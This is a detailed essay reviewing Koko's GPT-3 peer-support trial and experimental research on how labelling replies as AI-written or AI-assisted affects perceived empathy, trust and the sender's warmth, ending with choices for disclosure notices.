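Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, described the trial on Twitter in January 2023, and Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes most of what he wrote. He said Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way, with more than 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to "well under a minute". But he added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", and that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

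Many readers took this to mean that seekers had liked the messages until they found out about the AI. *Discord's Kokobot triggers an ethics controversy* reported that users stopped rating the messages highly once they learned that humans hadn't written them alone. *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns* gave a similar account, and Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko had not informed recipients at all. On this reading, the trial would show that disclosure destroys the benefit of an AI draft.

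Morris soon said that he had been misunderstood. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said seekers had known about the AI throughout, because Koko explained it when they joined and every assisted message carried a note saying "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include the note. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), Morris repeated that recipients had always seen that Koko Bot had helped, and that offering the drafts had improved ratings.

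If this is right, the trial can't show that disclosure destroyed the benefit. To show that, Koko would have needed higher ratings from seekers who didn't know about the AI than from seekers who did. Morris describes only seekers who saw the note and still rated the messages highly. The people who stopped liking the messages had known about the AI from the beginning, so learning about it can't have changed their minds.

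Morris's own explanation is that he had read too many of the drafts. He told Vice that he came to notice their "flavor" and to recognise the ones that supporters had barely edited. He told Gizmodo that they were well written but "sort of formulaic". Koko compared them in its statement to the fourth message on LinkedIn congratulating someone on a work anniversary. Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy* quotes him as saying that such a message "feels right", but "I don't feel supported". This is one man's impression, but he had seen far more of these drafts than the raters in most studies. It fits the concern that a template which comforts someone once will become less comforting with repetition.

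The trial also doesn't prove that the benefit survives disclosure. Morris told Vice that recipients "could decide to read or not" the note, and nobody has reported how many did. Those who read it may not have understood it, because Koko Bot was already the name of the chatbot that carried all messages on the service. When Vice tried Koko, the bot offered supporters stock openings such as "I've been there" and asked them to add a few sentences. A seeker could easily have thought that "in collaboration with Koko Bot" meant this kind of help. The supporters may not have known what they were using either. The journalist Ian Graber-Stiehl writes that the drafts came with the words "I'm just a robot", but that users didn't know at the time that GPT-3 had written them.

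The higher ratings are also hard to interpret. Morris said the feature was opt-in, so the supporters who used it may have differed from those who didn't, and they may have used it on posts that were easier to answer. He gave a significance level but no averages, and told Vice that Koko had no plans to publish the study. The halved response time is ambiguous too. If it means the time supporters spent on each reply, they had previously spent less than two minutes, and the drafts halved the little effort that a seeker could have valued.

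### Whether a note is consent

Much of the criticism of Koko came from people who thought that seekers hadn't known about the AI. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that deceiving vulnerable people "should always raise red flags". *Hidden use of ChatGPT* quotes the ethicist Art Caplan, who said the trial was "highly unethical" if Koko had run it without clients' knowledge or consent. The note about Koko Bot answers some of this criticism, as long as seekers noticed and understood it.

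Other objections apply even if they did. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that people who seek support are vulnerable, and that anyone testing a technology on them should "overly disclose" the test. New Scientist pointed out that most of Koko's users are adolescents. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked who would be accountable if the AI suggested something harmful, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the volunteers who chose to use the AI.

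Koko also had no approval from an institutional review board, the type of committee that reviews research on human subjects in the United States. Morris argued that a university would have counted the trial as exempt from the usual consent rules because it added no risk, deceived nobody and collected no identifying information. He may have been right about the exempt category, since the University of Washington's board also classed the HAILEY trial as exempt. But the HAILEY researchers asked the board, while Morris made the decision himself about his own company's experiment. HAILEY's participants had also read and agreed to a consent form, and no seeker received what they wrote. After the criticism, Koko said its clinical advisers would meet to discuss guidelines for future work, including review by a board.

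Morris's point that the feature was opt-in doesn't settle the question of consent either, because only the supporters opted in. Seekers got a note attached to a message they had already received, at a time when they might have badly wanted to read it. Koko could easily have asked them earlier. Its chatbot already asked every seeker several questions before passing on a post, and it could have added one about whether they minded a reply written with an AI's help.

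## Whether perceived empathy survives an AI label

Koko's GPT-3 trial couldn't show how a note about the AI affected seekers' ratings. Controlled experiments can, because researchers randomly assign what each reader is told about the author. In the experiments here, either a person or a machine wrote the whole reply, whereas in real AI-drafted replies a volunteer may have changed half the words. The simpler case is best for measuring the label penalty, the fall in perceived empathy when people believe that an AI wrote the text.

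### Crossing the author and the label

When researchers label every reply honestly, they can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. If people like human and AI replies equally, they may not care who wrote them, or the AI's replies may be better written and the label may cancel out that advantage. To tell which, researchers have to use a crossed design, in which they put false labels on some of the replies so that each kind of text appears under each label.

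Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, ran an experiment with about 450 people. Each participant described a complicated situation they were dealing with. Either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply, and the researchers kept human and AI replies to a similar length. The original participant then read the reply under a label that named a person or Bing Chat as the writer, regardless of who had actually written it. Finally, they rated how much the reply made them feel heard on six items, such as "understood" and "cared for", each on a scale from 1 to 7.

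The figures below come from a re-analysis of the public data, published on a Korean statistics course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*. The four averages are estimates calculated from the overall average for each author and label and the gaps between the groups.

| Feeling heard, out of 7 | Label names a person | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the reply | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| An AI wrote the reply | 6.1 | 5.4 |

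The label penalty is the difference across each row, where only the label changes, and the advantage of the AI's text is the difference down each column, where only the text changes. Honestly labelled replies from a person score 5.5. Honestly labelled AI replies gain about 0.6 on that for better wording and lose about 0.7 for the label, which leaves them at 5.4, practically a tie. The study was too small to rule out a modest lead for either side, since the true difference could plausibly be anything from a third of a standard deviation in the person's favour to a fifth in the AI's.

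The two effects can be added together because the label lowered ratings of human-written replies as much as machine-written ones. Readers therefore can't just have been penalising faults in the chatbot's prose. Koko's earlier experiment, in which replies carried a robot's name, found a similar drop among people actually seeking support, but its robot also apologised for itself. Yin and colleagues found the drop with only a plain statement of the source.

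People who got a reply from a person but believed it came from a machine had the lowest average in the table, 4.8. Authorship spillover could have a similar effect on a support service, where volunteers might get little credit for replies they wrote entirely themselves.

Participants also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, whether the responder understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder.

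| Rating, out of 7 | Advantage of AI text | Label penalty | Honest AI minus honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reply | 0.69 | 0.32 | +0.37 |
| Responder understood me | 0.72 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| Feeling heard | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.11 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.29 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, although the one for accuracy comes close. The pattern is clearer in the label penalties. The AI's wording raised every rating by a similar amount, but the label penalty was almost three times as large for connection as for accuracy. People who thought a machine had written the reply could still see that it described their situation correctly, but they felt much less close to whatever had written it.

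The penalty also depended on what people thought of Bing Chat. The AI label lowered ratings of feeling heard by about 0.9 points among people who were neutral about Bing Chat, but by less than 0.1 among those who rated it two points above neutral on a scale from −3 to 3. The penalty may therefore shrink as people grow fonder of chatbots, but the order of the data suggests that participants rated Bing Chat after reading the reply, so being comforted by it may have improved their opinion.

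### One machine text under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people, in which AI wrote every reply. In the first study, the researchers told participants they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Everyone wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited a minute while their partner supposedly composed an answer, and then read a language model's reply.

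In studies by Rubin and colleagues, people who believed that a person had answered rated the reply as more empathic than people who believed an AI had, by about a third of a standard deviation. Across the studies, they also found the replies more supportive and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The results held when the researchers varied the language model, the length of the reply and the delay before it arrived.

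This design has no human-written replies for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI writes better than people do. It does match the decision of a service that already uses AI to write replies and is considering whether to disclose it. Disclosure would leave the text the same and change only the seeker's belief about who wrote it. Going by these results, the service would get better ratings without disclosure, so if it looked only at ratings, it would have a reason never to disclose.

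An independent replication of the first study suggests that better models don't remove the penalty. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed ratings from 272 people. The average empathy rating was 9.2 out of 10 when participants thought a person had replied and 8.5 when they thought an AI had, a penalty of about 0.47 standard deviations, slightly larger than in the original study. Participants still found the replies they attributed to an AI very empathetic.

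An AI label lowers ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a study in which Rubin and colleagues prompted a model to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern. Readers rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated the other two kinds higher when they thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern, with a clear drop for shared feeling and concern and a smaller, statistically uncertain drop for understanding. These findings agree with the gap between accuracy and connection in Yin and colleagues' results.

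The pattern suggests that some sentences in an AI-drafted reply will keep more of their effect than others when the seeker learns that software wrote them. "You've been covering two jobs since March" can be accurate whoever wrote it, but "I'm so sorry it got as far as crying in the car park" depends on somebody being sorry. Language models tend to follow a template that often opens with a sentence of the second kind. A service that intends to label its drafts might do better to have the software restate the problem and let the volunteer express sympathy.

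Rubin and colleagues also asked participants who were told their reply came from a person how much they thought an AI had helped with it. The more help they suspected, the less empathy and support they found in the reply. Nobody had suggested to these participants that their partner might use AI. Their situation was much like that of a seeker who gets an unlabelled message on a service with a drafting button and wonders whether AI helped write it.

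The suspicion may result from the low rating rather than cause it, since someone who finds a reply cold or generic might decide that a machine helped write it. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the researchers assigned the belief beforehand, and it lowered the ratings of human-written replies. That supports the idea that suspicion does harm, at least when people think a machine wrote everything. It is less clear whether suspecting a little help does the same harm. Zhao found no statistically significant effect, but the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. Zhao also wonders whether people are becoming more tolerant of others who use AI, provided they believe that the response still comes from a person.

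### Readers judging other people's problems

In other experiments, readers still rated the AI's replies above human ones when they knew which replies the AI had written. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed 556 people short accounts of good or bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by ChatGPT. Participants rated the compassion in both replies on a five-point scale and chose the better one.

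Without labels, ChatGPT's replies scored 0.65 points higher than replies from people whom the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing. With true labels, the lead fell to 0.27. A further experiment compared ChatGPT's replies with those of trained volunteers on a crisis line in Toronto. Without labels, ChatGPT led by 0.83 points and readers preferred its reply in 74% of pairs. With true labels, it led by 0.38 points and readers preferred its reply in 62% of pairs. True labels therefore removed more than half of ChatGPT's lead in both comparisons, but not all of it. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, and the warmth of their voices may not come across in writing.

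Ovsyannikova and colleagues never used false labels, so they can't say whether the AI label lowered ChatGPT's scores or the human label raised the volunteers'. One result from their last experiment also seems to contradict Rubin and colleagues. When every reply was truthfully labelled, ChatGPT's lead was largest in caring (3.24 to 2.69) and smaller in understanding (3.23 to 2.99). If readers doubt that a machine can care, the AI label should have lowered its caring score the most.

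The two teams probably got different results because they asked about different things. In their questions about caring, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked whether a reply expressed empathy or offered support and comfort, which an onlooker can judge from the words alone. These ratings are therefore close to a measure of expressed empathy, and there is no obvious reason for an AI label to change them much. Rubin and colleagues' participants had written about their own lives and were judging whether somebody had felt something for them.

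Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, went further and found in their first experiment that the label made no statistically significant difference to any rating. Like Yin and colleagues, they crossed author and label, and they added a group that got no information about the author. Each of the 641 participants rated five pieces of advice from a set of 50 by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend whose relationship might be about to end. The AI's advice scored higher for overall quality, for understanding the friend's feelings and for motivation to help.

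The experiment was large, and the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They expected a penalty for the AI label, so they had no obvious reason to miss one. The result is good evidence that the penalty can be much smaller than the advantage of the AI's text.

On all four ratings, and for both kinds of advice, average scores were lower under the AI label than under the human one. The overall quality rating of the AI's advice, for example, fell from 4.13 out of 5 to 3.91. The label's effect on overall quality missed the strict 1% threshold for statistical significance that Festor and colleagues had set, but it would have passed the usual 5% threshold. Since the averages all point the same way, the lack of a significant result isn't good evidence that there was no penalty.

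The researchers suspected that the label had been too easy to miss, since 288 of the original 931 participants couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. These people were probably not spread evenly across the groups. The final sample had 268 people in the AI group, 218 in the human group and 155 in the group without a label. If about 310 started in each, roughly one in seven of the AI group misremembered, compared with half of those who had been told nothing. So people may remember an AI label better than the overall figure suggests, while those who get no label often make their own assumptions about the author.

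In a second experiment, with 500 people, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a robot or a person. This time, advice labeled as AI received lower ratings on two of the four measures. Overall quality averaged 3.60 under the AI label and 3.91 under the human one. Emotional empathy, the sense that the author had felt or lived through something similar, averaged 3.08 and 3.41. The AI's advice still had a higher average for overall quality than the human advice, so the advantage of its text again outweighed the effect of the label.

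Across its two experiments, the study found a small penalty that became clearer when the label was made clearer, so it is only partly right to say that it found no penalty. The significant effects in the second experiment were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, while those in Yin's, Rubin's and Zhao's experiments were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

One reason for the gap may be that nobody in Festor and colleagues' study was getting advice about their own relationship. Advice can also be useful whoever gives it, whereas comfort depends more on the giver. The choice of texts probably mattered too, because the researchers used the advice that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 had been told to sound like a person when writing its share. An AI label on such text may not remind readers of what they dislike about machine writing.

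The unlabelled group in Festor and colleagues' first experiment suggests that the AI label lowers ratings more than the human label raises them. Without a label, the AI's advice scored 4.08 for overall quality, much nearer to its score under the human label than to its score under the AI label, and the other three ratings show the same pattern. Readers seem to assume that a person wrote a text unless someone says otherwise, so "penalty" describes the effect better than "human empathy premium", the Harvard institute's term for Rubin and colleagues' result. The comparison is shaky, though, because so many people dropped out of the unlabelled group.

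### Feeling heard and choosing who listens

On a real service, people may be able to choose whether a person or a machine replies. Wenger and colleagues let participants make this choice repeatedly, always with true labels. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply from that source.

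Participants chose the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher when they got them. In the second study, AI replies scored about 0.8 points higher out of seven, both for empathy and for feeling heard. Ordinary students working as research assistants wrote the human replies in that study. When Wenger and colleagues switched to replies from crisis responders and other people selected for their empathy, the AI's lead fell to about 0.2 points. A large part of its earlier lead therefore came from being compared with unremarkable human replies.

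The fourth study is closer to peer support. Participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would like an empathetic response, and chose a person or an AI to respond to each. They later received replies to up to two of these situations, one from each source they had chosen. They chose a person 58% of the time. About half chose people for most of their situations, and a quarter chose the AI for most. Participants again rated the AI's replies higher, by about a quarter of a point out of seven, for both empathy and how heard they felt.

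Here the honestly labelled AI did slightly better than in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where it only matched human replies. Giving participants a choice may have helped, because they got AI replies only about situations they had decided to take to an AI, and they may have picked ones where an AI reply would be enough. Participants who always chose people were the most likely to dislike an AI reply, but they never rated one. The same sorting would happen on a service that gave seekers this choice, so the result is a fair guide to that kind of service but a poor guide to one that sends AI text to everybody.

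Wenger and colleagues call it a paradox that people choose to hear from a human but rate the AI's replies higher. The choice makes more sense if people want something from a reply that ratings of empathy and feeling heard don't capture. Participants also rated how authentic the replies felt and how connected they felt to whoever wrote them, and on these ratings the AI had no reliable lead over high-quality human replies. Someone who mainly wants contact with another person might reasonably choose a human reply even if it is clumsier.

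Desmond Ong, who worked on Rubin's research and several other studies of AI empathy, told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to when they need help again, which is one reason connection should matter. This reason applies better to TalkLife, whose members can come across the same people for years, than to Koko. On Koko, a stranger sends one short message and disappears, so the seeker has no future relationship to lose.

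Rubin and colleagues offered some participants a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many preferred to wait. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, those who did expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely, while those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. The magazine Nautilus reports that 40% of people said they would wait up to two years for a human reply. Nobody can have tested whether they would, so the figure is better evidence of how strongly people felt than of what they would do when they needed support.

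Some participants were willing to wait for a person to read what they had written, even if they would get no reply. With no wording to judge, they must have wanted the attention itself. Ratings of replies can't capture this wish. A volunteer who uses a drafting tool can still offer human attention, which the tool doesn't, provided they have read the post.

The label's effect on how people feel later is harder to judge. Rubin and colleagues found that the label affected emotions as well as ratings, but participants reported those emotions soon after reading. In contrast, the experiment with 25-minute conversations found no difference between participants who thought their partner was a person and those who thought it was an AI, though a label could matter more for a single short reply.

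These experiments also don't show how labels affect people in serious distress. Their participants were paid volunteers or students earning course credit, and even those who described real problems did so at a researcher's request. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that people in acute need might react differently. They might care more about who is answering, or be so grateful for kind words that they hardly notice the label. Koko's robot experiment is still the closest test with people who were actually seeking support.

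### The media equation and the effort account

The results of Yin, Rubin and Zhao show that labels make a difference to people who are reading about their own troubles. For these readers, this rules out the strictest reading of the media equation, which implies that people respond to the words alone. The weaker version of the theory fits the evidence better, because much of the response remains when people know, or think they know, that a machine wrote the reply. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, AI replies that were honestly labeled still averaged about 5.4 out of 7 for feeling heard.

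But a high rating doesn't prove that people were responding socially. A reader can feel understood by a passage in a novel that describes exactly what they are going through, even though the novelist has never heard of them and they don't think of the book as a friend. A labelled reply may comfort people in the same way, by describing their trouble well. This would explain why accuracy and understanding survive the label best, without assuming that people apply social rules to machines.

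The effort account predicted the penalty, and it can explain why connection suffers most. Sympathy means more when it takes the other person some effort, while a correct description is useful even if it took almost none. But Wenger and colleagues' participants credited the AI with more effort than people. If they meant what they said, a lack of effort can't be why they preferred to choose people.

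They may have thought instead that a machine has no feelings to share, however hard it seems to work. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, takes this view. At a conference covered by Nautilus, she said that when a chatbot says it feels your pain, "it's just faking it". The two explanations imply different reactions to a volunteer who dashes off a reply. The volunteer should lose nearly as much credit as a machine if effort is what counts, but much less if the capacity to feel is what counts.

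Part of the penalty may have nothing to do with empathy. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which people discussed conspiracy theories with a language model that the researchers presented as either an AI or a person. Under the AI label, participants found the discussion less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. They hadn't come for sympathy, so a lack of it can't explain these reactions. Some of them may have been wary of AI, as some support seekers will be.

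The experiments are also a weak test of whether social responses are automatic, because Reeves and Nass's claim concerns people who aren't making an effort to keep the source in mind. Researchers who study labels make participants think about the source. They state it shortly before the ratings, exclude people who forget it, and ask questions that require thinking about it, such as how connected someone feels to "the responder". A defender of the media equation could argue that these questions produced much of the penalty. The clearer result in Festor and colleagues' second experiment, which showed the label on every page, is consistent with this argument, but it would also be expected if more people noticed the label.

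Measures that don't mention the author would test the media equation more fairly. In Aharoni and Fridlund's mock interview, smiles showed a difference that did not appear in the ratings. On a support service, researchers could randomly vary the label's prominence and record whether seekers reply or post again the next time they are struggling.

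## Disclosure when a person and a machine wrote the reply together

In the label experiments so far, readers learned that either a person or an AI had written the whole reply. Neither label fits the edited reply about Dana's accounts, in which the supporter and the software each wrote about half the words.

Shared authorship also seems normal among professionals who have drafting tools. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

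Labeling the reply as written by both a person and an AI would be more accurate. Readers see less empathy in a reply they attribute to an AI, and whether the joint label would reduce this effect depends on how much credit they give the person for taking part.

### A doctor's part in the answer

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked a digital health platform about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone saw the same answers, and only the stated author varied: a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. Only the joint label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and added to them.

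In the first experiment, empathy ratings were 0.27 standard deviations lower under the AI label than under the doctor label, and 0.26 lower under the joint label. Naming the doctor alongside the AI therefore made almost no difference. With 350 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a rough calculation suggests that a benefit of more than about 0.16 standard deviations is unlikely.

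The second experiment used a representative British sample and spelled out the doctor's role, describing the source as a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. The results were much the same. Under both labels that mentioned AI, participants found the advice less empathic and less reliable, and were less willing to follow it. They found it equally easy to understand under all three labels.

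The most surprising result is that replies with the joint label were also rated no more reliable than those labelled as AI, even though a doctor's fact-checking should reassure someone who thinks the doctor's edits add no warmth. Participants seem to have reacted to the mention of AI without thinking much about who had done what. If support seekers do the same, a notice that carefully describes a volunteer's contribution may have the same effect as one that says only "AI".

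Vannoy and colleagues describe another experiment, in which participants trusted emails most when they were labelled as written by a person and least when they were labelled as written by an AI. Emails labelled "AI-assisted" came in between, although people had written all of them. That may be because "AI-assisted" presents the person as the author and the AI as a helper, whereas Reis and colleagues' second experiment presented the chatbot as the author and the doctor as an editor. But their first experiment simply named both, and it found no benefit. The studies also measured different things, and someone can trust an email without finding it empathic.

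Describing the collaboration more sympathetically doesn't reliably help. Vannoy and colleagues also review 16 experiments on creative writing, in which readers liked the same text less when they thought an AI had written it. Presenting the use of AI as a collaboration did little to change this. In research on apologies, simply acknowledging the AI's help did not make the apology seem authentic again.

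### What the label does to the sender

A seeker who reads a jointly written reply may be judging the volunteer as much as the text. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 399 people about the sender of a short message. Participants imagined that the sender was a friend called John, with whom they were organising a neighbourhood event. For half of them, the message ended with the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

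In the first study, John either apologised for a badly received event or blamed the participant for it. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John had, and how likely a cold person would be, each from 1 to 9. Khadpe and colleagues combined the two ratings into a score:

score = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

A participant who gave 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one would produce a score of 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't indicate which kind of person sent it.

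Without the label, the apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With it, both averaged 0.50, so on this measure a labelled apology was no evidence that John was warm. The effort account similarly predicts that a kind message is weaker evidence of a caring sender on a service with a drafting button.

The second study added messages in which John thanked the participant or bragged about his own work. This time participants rated John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

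| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever a message reveals about its sender, whether good or bad. The evidence is much stronger for messages that reflect well on the sender. The falls for thanks and apologies were large and statistically significant, but the rises for brags and blame could easily be due to chance, as could the shift for blame in the first study. Still, John's warmth did not fall for all four messages, as we would expect if people simply disliked anyone who used AI.

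Nearly all supportive replies are meant to be warm, so volunteers are in the same position as John when he apologises. A label could put them at a considerable disadvantage, and they rarely send anything harsh enough to benefit from one.

Participants were quite charitable about John's motives. Khadpe and colleagues asked those who had seen the label why he had used AI, and about half of the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the right words. Only 9 of 145 suggested that he didn't care about the other person. Many volunteers would also use a drafting tool for help with wording. Yet despite participants' charitable explanations, John still seemed less warm and less competent to them.

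Some studies of AI assistance may find little harm because they ask readers to judge the message rather than the sender. In *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), a label about AI assistance had no significant effect on how readers, mostly university students of science and technology, perceived a message's tone, clarity or ability to convey what the sender meant. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) describes an experiment in which half the readers saw a notice that an AI tool had generated "elements" of the reply. Even with the notice, readers found replies more helpful when the writer had received suggestions for the whole message than when the suggestions had come sentence by sentence. A seeker could find a labelled reply clear and useful and still feel that the volunteer had cared less.

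Average ratings can also hide disagreement between readers. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that disclosure often made ratings of the same piece of writing vary more. On a support service, a small drop in the average rating could therefore mean that most seekers hardly mind and a few mind very much.

### Help that the reader can't see

Before language models could write whole replies well, researchers studied "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) asked 219 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue by text. They decided at random whether each person could use Google's suggested replies. Nobody could tell which of the messages they received were suggestions.

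People who like using suggestions may differ from people who don't, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Hohenstein and colleagues instead used random assignment to isolate the differences in use that came purely from having suggestions available, and estimated how those differences changed the other person's opinion. The more a partner used suggestions, the more cooperative they seemed and the closer the other person felt to them.

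However, the more participants thought their partner was using suggestions, the less cooperative they found the partner and the less close they felt, whether or not the partner had used any. Their guesses were only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22). Some people therefore benefited from suggestions without being suspected, while others were judged less favorably for messages they had typed themselves.

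The finding about actual use supports a causal claim, but the finding about suspicion does not, because the poor impression may have come before the suspicion, as with Rubin's result on suspected AI help. Smart replies are also very different from a drafted message of support, since they made up only about 14% of the messages people sent.

More recently, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-mediated social support*, sorted support messages into four groups: those written by a person alone, by an AI chatbot alone, by the AI and then modified by a person, and by a person with the AI's guidance. The AI's messages, modified or not, were more likely than those by people alone to contain both information and emotional support, which made them seem more helpful and more authentic.

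Messages written with the AI's guidance were more likely than the AI's own messages to answer a disclosure with one from the writer's own life, which made them seem more authentic. They still seemed more authentic after Meng and colleagues accounted for such differences in content.

These results suggest that a person's contribution helps most when it is visible in the reply itself. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, everyone read the same text, so only the label indicated a doctor's involvement. A seeker can see the volunteer's contribution in a line such as "Same thing at my last job".

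A vague label, such as a note that AI helped write the edited reply, may make the seeker wonder whether the last job the supporter mentioned was real. The supporter would then lose credit for the most personal sentence in the message because they had accepted help with two others. A note identifying those two sentences as AI suggestions would avoid this problem, but the seeker would also learn that the sympathy in the opening line came from the software.

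### Patients and their doctors' messages

The largest relevant study of messages from a known sender comes from healthcare. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Participants read imagined exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors had written some of the answers and GPT-3.5 the others, which doctors then edited minimally. The researchers varied the label independently of the actual author, and left some answers of each kind unlabelled.

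Participants rated the AI's answers 0.30 points higher out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. This drop was no larger for the possible cancer than for the repeat prescription, which the researchers had not expected.

Since the label had much the same effect on both kinds of answer, an honestly labelled AI answer would score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than an honestly labelled human one. But in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where people read replies about their own lives, the label cancelled out the AI's entire advantage. Perhaps patients want useful information from a clinic's message more than closeness. The patients in Cavalier and colleagues' survey were also imagining the problem, and the AI's answers tended to be longer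 and more detailed than the doctors'.

Cavalier and colleagues then asked participants to rank five ways of disclosing AI's involvement, and 893 people replied. The shortest was the most popular, with a third of them ranking it first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". Duke is adopting this wording.

The ranking shows which notice people like, but the researchers didn't test whether that notice affects people's responses to a message differently from the other four. People may also like it because it plays down the AI's role. It is quite accurate for a doctor who writes a message and accepts a few suggestions, but it gives too much credit to one who glances at a finished draft and approves it. A support service that used the same notice would describe the edited reply about Dana's accounts fairly but mislead people about the fully drafted reply.

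### Where, when and how to tell the seeker

A service that decides to disclose AI drafting has several choices to make, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Choice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One notice for the whole service, or a label on each message | Partly tested, with accommodation listings and advertisements for doctors |
| Before or after the seeker reads the reply | Not compared |
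| "AI", or "a person and AI" | Tested with medical advice and emails |
| What exactly the person did | Tested in part, mostly with imagined messages; patients have also ranked some wordings |
| Whether each seeker can choose to be told | Proposed but not tested |

The first choice goes back to an experiment in *How the Perception that Profile Text was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019). Participants imagined that they were looking for somewhere to stay on Airbnb and rated how far they trusted ten hosts, based on short profiles that the hosts had really written. Some participants were told that an AI system had written every profile from information the hosts supplied, and each profile carried a reminder of this. Their average trust was 66.6 out of 100, the same as among participants who thought the hosts had written everything.

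Trust fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture. In a later study of 208 people, the researchers labelled some profiles as AI-generated and the rest as regular. The profiles chosen for the AI label had scored 1.8 points higher than the others when nobody mentioned AI, but scored about 2.5 points lower with the labels. Jakesch and colleagues named this the "Replicant Effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. They suggest that people pay attention to who wrote a text only when the authors differ.

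The later experiments on empathy don't support the policy this evidence favors, which is to have AI help with every reply and say so once. Each participant in Reis and colleagues' experiments saw only one kind of label, as in Jakesch and colleagues' first study, but those who saw the AI label still gave lower ratings. Rubin's participants read a single reply and had nothing to compare it with. People may care more about who answers a person in difficulty than about who describes a spare room. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2019, when few people had read much machine-written text.

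A general notice can also lower people's opinion of someone before they read anything that person has written. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions said the doctor used AI. The doctor's average empathy rating was 4.00 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.72 when it said AI helped with treatment, and 3.80 even when it said AI helped only with administration. Mentioning AI also made participants less willing to make an appointment.

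These differences are small, and an advertisement that mentions AI may make the doctor seem proud of using it. But people expected less empathy even though using AI for paperwork doesn't show how a doctor talks to patients. A notice on the front page of a support service might similarly affect how seekers view volunteers who never use the drafting tool, an example of authorship spillover. With labels on individual messages, seekers would at least know which replies had involved AI. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, trust in the profiles marked as regular did not fall.

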